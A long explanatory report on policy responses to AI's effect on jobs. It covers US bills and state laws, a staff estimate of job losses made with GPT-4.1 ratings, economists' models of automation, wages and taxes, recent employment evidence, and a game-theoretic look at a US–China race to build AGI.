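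Sanders is using data centres to bargain over jobs. AI companies now benefit from deadlock in Congress because they can keep building data centres. Under the bill, deadlock would stop construction, giving them a reason to lobby for worker protections. But any Congress willing to pass the halt could pass the protections directly, and a later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of its conditions. The condition about jobs is also vague. No policy could prevent all displacement, but a small subsidy for firms that kept their staff might be enough to meet the condition.

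American companies could not easily escape the bill by building in Canada, because it would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, describes this as a ban on exporting advanced chips and computing hardware, but the bill's definition also covers ordinary computers and networking equipment if the buyer wants them for AI at that scale. Few countries, if any, have laws that would qualify, so the ban would affect allies as well as China.

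The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The estimate of 97 million jobs

Five months earlier, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee had estimated in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. That is nearly two-thirds of the roughly 152 million jobs in the government's 2023 survey of employers.

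The staff started from a federal database that divides occupations into tasks. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, to rate 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations. For each task, the model chose whether machines would be able to do all of it within ten years, part of it, all of it with a person involved, or none of it. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, and converted the score into a share of workers displaced. They then calculated:

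jobs lost = sum over all occupations of (share displaced × employment in 2023)

The share was 89% for fast-food and counter workers. About 3.7 million people did this work in 2023, so the formula gives 3.3 million lost jobs.

The total depends heavily on how the staff converted scores into shares, which they do not explain in their account of the method. Suppose machines could do every task in an occupation, but only with a person involved. The staff would estimate that half of the workers would lose their jobs if they counted such tasks as half automated, but only a quarter if they counted them as a quarter automated.

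The method also counts a task a machine could do as work a person will lose. It does not account for whether the machine would be cheaper, whether employers would buy it or what new jobs might appear. The staff do not report checking the model's ratings with people who do the work. Some of the results look doubtful, such as the loss of 40% of registered nurses' jobs and 61% of janitors' jobs, which would require cheap, dexterous robots as well as better software.

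The staff admit that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result "one potential future". The number is of very little use as a forecast. The ranking of occupations may be a rough guide to where employers will try automation first, though a reader could probably have guessed that customer service would rank near the top.

The staff also collected statements from the companies, which are better evidence. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected to have about 10% fewer operations staff over five years, while the business grew by more than 25%. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, advertised savings of 24–40% on its customers' driver costs and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Companies may exaggerate to impress investors, but even JPMorgan's forecast is much lower than the staff's estimate that 76% of bookkeeping and accounting clerks could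 lose their jobs in ten years.

The report's proposals included a 32-hour week without loss of pay, worker representatives on company boards, and taxes on automation. It did not recommend stopping any type of AI.

### Rules for employers

The laws and bills below apply to the sale or use of AI, or to employers of a certain size, rather than to the training of models.

| Measure | Trigger | Requirement or cost | Status in early December 2026 |
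|---|---|---|---|
| California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) | An employer relies solely or primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone | A person must check the decision; $500 per violation | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| California's SB 951 | AI is the whole or a substantial cause of job losses in a mass layoff | The employer adds information about AI to its advance notice | Signed |
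| New York's AI Labor Information Act | A business has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded | Yearly report on AI and jobs; up to $500 a day for failing to report | Passed by the legislature; governor's decision due by the end of the year |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (federal) | A company sells AI, or uses an open-weight model to cut workforce costs | A tax whose rate rises with unemployment | Introduced in August |

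The No Robo Bosses Act allows an employer to use software when deciding whom to dismiss, but not to rely "solely" on it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on the software must have a person corroborate the decision with evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or samples of the employee's work. The employer must then tell the employee that it used the software and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. The reviewer therefore has to do more than click "approve", though the law sets no minimum time for a review. Tobey, Carr and Atleson write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state bans relying solely on software.

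The law would not stop an employer from replacing its staff. Suppose an insurer has 50 claims handlers. If its software picks 20 to dismiss, a person would have to check each decision. If the directors decide to dismiss all 50 and have software process the claims, the law would not apply, because people made the decision. This fits the stated aim of human oversight of AI in the workplace (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

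Legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an early draft let workers sue for damages themselves, whereas the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Legislators removed "deactivation", the usual term for a platform such as Uber shutting out a driver, from the main requirements, so many gig workers are probably not covered.

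SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom also signed on 30 September, deals more directly with replacement. California already required employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and the notice must now include information about AI if AI was a substantial cause. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The objection has some force against SB 947, because a manager has to gather evidence in each case, although a careful employer would do that anyway in case of a lawsuit. It is weak against SB 951, which adds a little information to a notice the employer already has to write.

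A few laws forbid replacing workers with AI. California recently barred its state university from replacing faculty with AI and required public school employees and contractors to be human, according to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). A 2024 New York law restricts the state from replacing its own workers with AI until July 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024). These laws all cover public employers. A state agency has no competitor that can undercut it by automating, whereas a private insurer bound by the same rule might lose customers to an insurer in another state that automates.

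Unions have won some limits in the private sector. Sanders's staff cite dockworkers' contracts that include protections against automation, and an agreement at ZeniMax that commits the video game company to using AI in ways that "augment human ingenuity and capacities". A contract can distinguish tools from replacements more precisely than a statute because both sides know the jobs, but fewer than one in ten American workers belong to a union.

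### Counting the jobs

New York's legislature chose to collect information before restricting anything. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), better known as the AI Labor Information Act, would require businesses to estimate how many employees they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. Unfilled vacancies matter because a company can shrink for years without layoffs. The state would publish totals by industry, region and business size.

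State Senator George Borrello objected that an employer cannot really know whether AI caused a change in jobs, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He has a point, because a company might install an AI system in January, lose its biggest customer in March and dismiss 30 people in May. The bill asks about jobs lost "in full or in part" because of AI, so the company could defend answering either 30 or zero.

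The sponsor's memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, argues that the existing evidence is too poor to guide policy. It cites research that attributes almost 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 to AI, nearly 5% of the total. Rough estimates from thousands of businesses would probably be better than a language model's assessment of job descriptions, provided the businesses had no strong reason to distort them. Businesses would have such a reason if a later law taxed them on the number they reported.

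Leaders of several unions have urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The unions include the AFL-CIO, which wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide and could ask for changes, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). If she signs the bill as it stands, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

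### Taxing AI to pay for jobs

Casar's August bill would raise the cost of AI by taxing large AI companies. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they would pay tax on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Including token value would presumably stop a company from avoiding the tax by bundling AI cheaply with other products. A new Work Protection Administration would spend the proceeds on jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

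The developer of a closed model would owe the same tax whether a nurse used the model to write up notes or an insurer used it in place of a claims handler. For an open-weight model, the company using it would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Airbnb might owe tax on its Qwen assistant if the assistant had let it employ fewer support staff. Airbnb could reply that it had instead answered more questions with the same number of staff, and the tax authority would face the difficulty that Borrello described.

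The tax would probably save few jobs directly. If a company replaced a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with AI services that cost $5,000, a 100% tax would raise the price of the services to $10,000, and the company would still save $40,000. The tax would be more likely to save jobs where AI was only slightly cheaper than a worker, and the jobs programme could help people who still lost theirs.

Sanders's staff proposed an excise tax on AI and automation, and an end to tax rules that let companies write off the cost of equipment quickly. They estimated that the second change would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Neither proposal requires anyone to prove that a machine replaced a worker, which makes both easier to administer than Casar's rule for open models. But both would also raise the price of equipment that helps workers.

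### Before or after the system exists

A rule on how employers use AI can target replacement because employers know what the system does and which workers they dismissed. But the rule applies only after somebody has built the system. Under the New York bill, a business that displaced a worker in January 2027 would not have to report it until March 2028, and the state could publish its totals as late as the end of that June, nearly 18 months after the worker left. By then the business might have lost the people who knew how to do the job without AI.

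A rule about development can stop a system before it reaches employers, and the regulator has to watch only a few large developers rather than about six million US employers. But the regulator has to guess how customers will use the system. S. 4214 would apply earliest, before anyone had installed the chips.

Rules triggered by layoffs also miss companies that never employed anyone to do the work. Suppose a new insurer opens with ten people and an AI claims system, and takes customers from an older one with 200 staff. The new insurer has dismissed nobody and is too small to have to report in New York unless it is publicly traded. The older insurer could truthfully blame its own layoffs on competition. A tax on AI sales would cover the new insurer's system, as would a limit on development if the underlying model was large enough.

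### Workers now and AGI later

Some critics think the debate about AGI draws attention away from people whom employers already mistreat with much simpler software. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in March 2023 that the letter calling for a pause dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that there were "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. A compute limit would not affect the simple software that employers use to dismiss slow warehouse workers.

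People who want both kinds of law can answer that the protections depend on each other, because the right to have a person review a dismissal is worth little if the employer no longer needs employees. S. 4214 combines the two causes. Its findings cite both a prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Casar introduced both his jobs bill and the ban on superintelligence, within seven weeks of each other.

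In 2026, California's narrow rules became law while the broad federal bills did not, which gives the critics some support. Republican control of Congress explains much of that difference, so it is weak evidence that talk of AGI crowded out help for workers. It is better evidence against combining all the measures in one bill. A senator who fears extinction but opposes sharing out AI companies' wealth could vote for a ban on superintelligence, but would have good reason to vote against S. 4214.

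## What economists say about limiting or redirecting automation

Few economists who study automation propose banning a type of AI to protect jobs. Some want governments to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable. Others expect such efforts to fail, and would let companies automate and have the government help the people who lose out. The disagreement is hard to settle because automation both takes work away from people and makes the economy richer, and either effect can be larger.

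### How automation affects wages

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines carry out. In the simplest version of their model, every task accounts for an equal share of income. If machines do a share *I* of the tasks, their owners receive that share and workers receive the rest:

wage = (1 − I) × output per worker

Suppose machines do 40 of 100 tasks and output per worker is 100, so the wage is 60. Employers then automate ten more tasks. Workers' share of output falls from 60% to 50%, but output rises because the machines are cheaper than people. The wage falls to 55 if output per worker rises to 110, and stays at 60 if it rises to 120. A larger rise would increase wages, though machine owners would gain more than workers.

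Workers have most to fear from a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so", and self-checkout tills are a common example. This is a problem for proposals to protect wages by limiting AI systems' computing power or ability. Such a limit might stop the systems that would raise output most, while employers kept installing mediocre chatbots.

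New kinds of work push wages back up. Suppose machines and people each do 50 of 100 tasks. If ten new tasks appear that only people can do, people do 60 of 110. With output at 110, the wage is 60 again.

| Tasks done by machines | Tasks done by people | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 110 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 110 | 60 |
| 99 | 1 | 6,000 | 60 |

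*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professions that required a degree. In American manufacturing, workers' share of the value they helped to produce fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

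In the last row of the table, where *I* is close to 1 and machines do 99 tasks out of 100, output has to be 60 times its original level to keep the wage at 60. Going from 98 tasks to 99 halves the workers' share, so output has to double. If machines did everything, the formula would give a wage of zero. People could still find work by charging no more than a machine cost, but those wages might not be enough to live on. New tasks would not help if machines learned them as quickly as people did, as AGI in Aguirre's sense would.

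The formula gives an average wage and assumes everybody has a job. A translator whose occupation disappears may lose most of her income in a year when the average wage rises.

### The case for redirecting AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI developers are wrong to aim at imitating people, which is how a machine passes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine that can imitate a worker can also replace the worker, and workers who are easy to replace lose their bargaining power and eventually their political influence. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that power would then be concentrated, and that people without it would have no way to get it back. He considers both automation and augmentation enormously beneficial, but argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to choose automation.

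He also thinks that imitating humans is too modest a goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task people did then, Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have tried to work out which innovations a government should favour if it cares about workers. The first draft of their paper, *Steering Technological Progress* (August 2020), used intelligent assistants that make people more productive as its example of a labour-friendly innovation. In the current version, they judge an innovation by whether it needs labour to work alongside it, how well paid the affected workers are, and how large a part labour plays in producing the goods concerned. An assistant for care workers would do well on all three, since care workers earn little and most of the cost of care is wages.

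Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology matters most where the safety net works badly. If a government could compensate, at no cost, everyone who lost out, it could let companies build whatever produced the most. In their model, steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labour, but beyond a certain point it becomes less useful, and the government should rely more on redistribution. This fits the simple formula, because changing the direction of technology does little for wages once hardly any tasks are left for people.

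### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson set out the most developed programme for redirecting automation in a paper published with the Brookings Institution in February 2026. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Their five categories show that few technologies meet this definition.

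| Type of technology | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces an electrician's hand tool | Uncertain |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Makes the electrician's expertise worth less |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need new skills to install | Good |
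| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Helps newcomers, but may hurt the experts |

A tool that only makes people faster is not clearly pro-worker. If electricians can wire a house in half the time and customers do not want twice as much wiring, the price falls and some electricians may earn less. A law that banned AI built to replace workers but permitted every tool would therefore still allow some systems that reduced wages.

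The paper illustrates this with three imaginary products for aircraft maintenance. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the third is "unequivocally" pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit such products may be rare.

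The paper's real examples are more modest. A Chinese delivery company added a chatbot that turned deaf couriers' typed messages into speech and customers' replies into text. The couriers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues because they could not phone customers, and the chatbot closed the gap. Another tool gives cleaners advice on each job and checks the result by camera. The paper compares it with the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guesses that the technology is much the same. As with the hospitals' X-ray program, the effect on workers depends on the employer.

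### Why companies might choose the wrong AI

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies buy too little AI that helps workers, even though companies should already be buying it if it is so valuable. They concede that they are relying on anecdotes and that nobody has an authoritative estimate.

One of their explanations is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because they have a strong union or know how to make a very profitable product. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn $30 in another job, and a machine could do the work for $35 an hour. The employer saves $5 by using the machine, but $35 has gone on machinery to free labour worth only $30, so the economy is $5 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that companies direct automation towards such tasks. Managers may also prefer machines because using them weakens a union.

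Developers have their own reasons to favour automation over tools that assist workers. Large AI companies have built their businesses on selling automation, and start-ups build what those companies or their customers will buy. The paper also blames an "ideological vision" among computer scientists that makes AGI the field's highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in a better assistant for electricians. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

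The nine remedies are all ways of steering AI, not of banning it. The government could:

- promote AI that supports staff in health care and education;
- hire more AI experts of its own;
- direct research grants towards AI that works well with people;
- hold competitions with prizes for the best systems;
- tax labour and machines more equally;
- enforce competition law against dominant AI companies;
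- give workers a say in how employers use AI;
- give people more control over AI trained on their work;
- relax licensing rules, so that a nurse with good software could do more of what only doctors may do now.

The first of these is probably the most practical. American government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so officials could favour helpful systems by deciding what to pay for. The hope for research grants looks optimistic. The paper describes the roughly $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI research from 2022 to 2024 as "surely enough" to make a difference, but a single leading AI company can invest many times that. Doctors might earn less under the last remedy.

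Acemoglu and Autor support the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. That prohibition is not meant to protect jobs, so their support does not conflict with favouring redirection for that purpose. Acemoglu again proposed redirection as the way to protect jobs in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, a July 2026 article in The Atlantic.

The programme depends on AGI being some way off. In February the paper judged that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. That judgement already looks doubtful for mathematics and much of programming, though no model had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee by November.

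### One worker's automation is another's opportunity

Some economists doubt that automation and augmentation are opposites. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automating a rare skill can open good jobs to people who lack it. For example, London's taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable and allowed almost anyone with a car to drive for Uber.

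In their model, a job has two tasks, only one of which needs a rare skill. One person normally does both because dividing the work is inefficient. Suppose there are 100 skilled workers, who each produce and earn $100 a day, and 200 unskilled workers, who each earn $50 a day elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task. Anyone can now spend the whole day on the other task and produce $140, or $84 after paying $56 for the AI. If employers compete for staff, all 300 workers could earn up to $84 a day, and their total daily pay would rise from $20,000 to $25,200.

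Each skilled worker loses $16 a day and each unskilled worker gains $34. But if there had been only the 100 skilled workers, adopting the same AI would have cut everyone's pay. Even employers who did not buy it could use it as a threat when negotiating wages. In this model, the effect on wages depends on whose skill the machine copies, not on whether its inventor meant it to replace people. Althoff and Reichardt (2025) likewise treat "simplification" as an effect of AI separate from automation and augmentation.

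Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 call-centre agents who provided software support as their employer gradually introduced an AI system that suggested what to say. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced improved by 34%, while the best gained almost nothing. The system handled the difficult part of the job, which was finding the answer, and the agents explained it.

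The taxi example shows both gains and losses for drivers. Agrawal and colleagues note that more than ten times as many Americans drive for Uber as worked as professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. But according to Acemoglu and colleagues, the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average income from work in 2000 to 55% in 2018. They decline to call the technology pro-worker, although they accept that many people gained a job they preferred to the alternatives.

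The argument also depends on people continuing to do a second task. Navigation software left the driving to people, but driverless taxis take it over. In a call centre, a system that can speak to customers removes the task that was supposed to give less skilled workers their opportunity. Agrawal and colleagues present their outcome as plausible rather than certain, and add that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains.

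### Knowing in advance

Joshua Gans, one of the three economists behind that argument, also criticises the Brookings definition in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. Drawing on Autor's own work, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so AI that gives more people an expert's abilities tends to reduce its value, though people who want cheaper medical advice may welcome this. Acemoglu and colleagues deal with the problem by most strongly favouring technologies that create new expertise, which leaves them with few examples.

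Governments might be unable to apply even a perfect definition of labour-replacing AI. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that inventors can design AI for a chosen effect on jobs, since they failed to predict the effects of the last round. He also asks, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, who would steer the technology. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues similarly that the results depend on millions of decisions by businesses rather than on a plan.

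Radiology supports the sceptics. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, but nearly a decade later American hospitals were still short of them. The Brookings paper itself gives only a "tentative" yes to whether a search tool for patent examiners is pro-worker. The tool would be pro-worker if it let examiners make deeper comparisons, but not if it only let the patent office manage with fewer examiners.

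Some of the nine remedies survive this objection. Equal tax rates for labour and machines do not require anyone to predict what a product will do, and a hospital can stop buying software that turns out badly. A ban on building labour-replacing systems has neither advantage. The regulator would have to guess what a system would do, and if the guess was wrong, nobody would find out because the system would not be built.

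### Blocking the technology or sharing the gains

Blocking automation raises costs. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and AI services could do the same work for $5,000, a ban would save the clerk's job but cost customers or shareholders $45,000 a year. If the clerk could find another job at $35,000, the government could instead allow the replacement and pay the clerk the $15,000 difference. Even if raising the money through taxes wasted another 30 cents per dollar, the total would be $19,500 a year, less than half the cost of the ban.

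The amount of output a country would lose by restricting such AI is very uncertain. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, whereas in 2024 Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 1% for the United States. In a $30 trillion economy, those gains would be worth $2.1 trillion and about $300 billion a year. Both estimates predate the models of 2026. If the lower one is right, a ban would cost little but would also save few jobs.

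Governments often do not pay compensation, which weakens the case for it. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that in American districts that lost work to Chinese imports, extra government payments made up for only about a tenth of the lost earnings. Compensation is even less likely when the gains go to another country. If an American company's software replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government cannot easily tax the company to support the people who worked there.

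Money also may not replace everything that people lose with their jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking concentrated job losses to early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments, partly because workers who can choose between several jobs can demand better treatment (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). He would use revenue from AI to create work in areas such as care and education. His proposal does not require blocking AI.

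### What tax models recommend

A tax is a milder way to discourage automation, and economists have calculated how high it should be. They start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that if a government can tax people's income and spending flexibly enough, it should not tax machines or anything else businesses use in production, because doing so makes production wasteful. Every model that supports a tax on machines assumes that the government cannot do something it would like to do.

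In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning assume that the government cannot set a separate income tax for each kind of worker. Under that assumption, a tax on robots helps the workers who compete with them. Using evidence on how industrial robots affected American wages, they calculate an ideal tax of between 1% and 3.7%, which is at most $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. They also find that the ideal tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. In their model, technological progress is always welcome if the government sets its taxes well.

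*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, supports a temporary tax on robots. In its model, people choose an occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. The best policy in the model is to tax robots, at roughly 5% in the first decade, until the workers who chose routine jobs have retired. A permanent tax would only encourage young people to enter jobs that machines can do more cheaply.

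In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the American tax system took 25.5–33.5% of what employers paid for labour, but only about 10% of the return on equipment and software in the 2010s, and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Congress has since made immediate write-offs for equipment permanent, which favours machines further. They calculated ideal rates of about 18% for labour and 27% for capital, and estimated that moving to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by about 4%. They recommended a separate automation tax of about 10% only if Congress could not change the other rates. The Brookings paper's call for equal treatment of workers and machines relies on this work.

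Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022) makes a strong economic argument for slowing automation. In their model, displaced workers need time to find new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime, and companies ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing automation would improve welfare by about 4%, even if the government did not care about inequality. Most of the benefit comes while workers are moving between jobs, so the findings support slowing automation but not restricting it permanently.

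A ban is equivalent to a tax so high that nobody pays it, and none of these models supports anything close to that. However, the models are calibrated mainly to robots and routine work, whereas a system that could do nearly every office job would leave displaced workers with far fewer occupations to move into. The models also leave out the risk of losing control of AI.

### Employment since ChatGPT

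The clearest signs of job losses so far are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of employees from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations that AI could affect strongly, such as programming and customer service, with those it could hardly affect. By July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole company equally. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

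Employment losses among young people were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young people's employment held up in occupations where people mostly use AI to augment their own work. This gives some support to economists who think the distinction matters. But heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 are other possible causes. The researchers found a similar pattern after excluding technology companies, so over-hiring in that industry is unlikely to explain all of the losses.

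*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study found no detectable difference in pay or hours between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not, and it could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish one measures the average effect on people who have jobs and could easily miss young people who were not hired.

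More recent American figures also suggest that the change is in hiring rather than dismissals. The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US estimate that the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing along its straight-line trend from 2005 to 2019. It has 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

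The gap of 1.5 million is a weak measure of AI's effect because it assumes the old trend would have continued. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing also casts doubt on AI's role, since employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised any work around it. The comparison of entry-level advertisements is more informative, because high interest rates also affected industries that use little AI.

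In August 2026, Goldman Sachs reported a similar pattern in several rich countries, according to the Korean news report *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026). Industries more exposed to automation by AI had seen slower job growth since the second half of 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. The pattern was especially noticeable in call centres and among new recruits. This period also begins slightly before ChatGPT's release.

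Call centre work is the best single occupation in which to test whether AI reduces employment, because chatbots handle routine questions more easily than other work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company builds its data largely from online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

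The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison cannot rule out other changes in customer service, such as better apps. Online profiles may also miss many call centre workers in poorer countries.

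The outcomes for people who left weaken the case that automation opens better jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of outsourced services, has so far avoided the decline. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure covers accounting and software as well as call centres, so it does not contradict Revelio Labs. Companies may also be moving work there from richer countries. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the overseas industry expand, according to Rogelberg's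 *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. This could happen if software that suggests answers let less experienced workers abroad handle harder calls, as Agrawal and colleagues would predict.

Together, the studies make it likely that AI has already reduced hiring in some occupations, but they show no sign of mass unemployment. The losses so far have come from ordinary chatbots and AI office assistants, which employers could keep using under a ban on superintelligence or a pause on training.

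## Agreements between countries

A country that restricts AI at home may still face competitors that do not. If the United States stopped its companies from building AGI, critics say, China would build it first and gain whatever wealth and military power it brought. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt, concedes that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, and so asks for a global treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

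### The race as a game

In the table below, each country either stops building AGI or races to build it. The scores are invented and show how well each country does, with the United States' score listed first.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, though both would have scored 3 if they had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

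The scores in the table hold only if the winner can control what it builds. If there is a 10% chance that it cannot, and both countries score −10 in that case, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The other scores change in the same way.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 3, 3 | −0.1, 2.6 |
| **US races** | 2.6, −0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Each country now does better to stop if the other stops, but still does better to race if the other races, because dropping out would leave it with the same risk of catastrophe and no chance of winning. Both countries stopping and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should stop only if it is at least about 70% sure that China will. If the chance of losing control were below about 7%, the original dilemma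 would return, and if it were 100%, neither country could gain by racing.

Inspections can change the answer even when the winner can control its AI perfectly. Go back to the first table and let *d* be the chance that one country catches the other cheating early enough to start racing itself. The cheat scores 4 if it gets away with it and 2 if it does not:

expected score from cheating = 4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d

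Whenever *d* is more than one half, this is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement, so the inspectors need not be especially good. But without an agreed limit, knowing more about a rival can do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could go faster by neglecting safety. The danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks.

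### Trump's race and Aguirre's answer

President Trump sees the situation as the first table describes it, and he expects the United States to win. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also said in the speech that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and he compared people who warn about AI to people who had warned about global warming.

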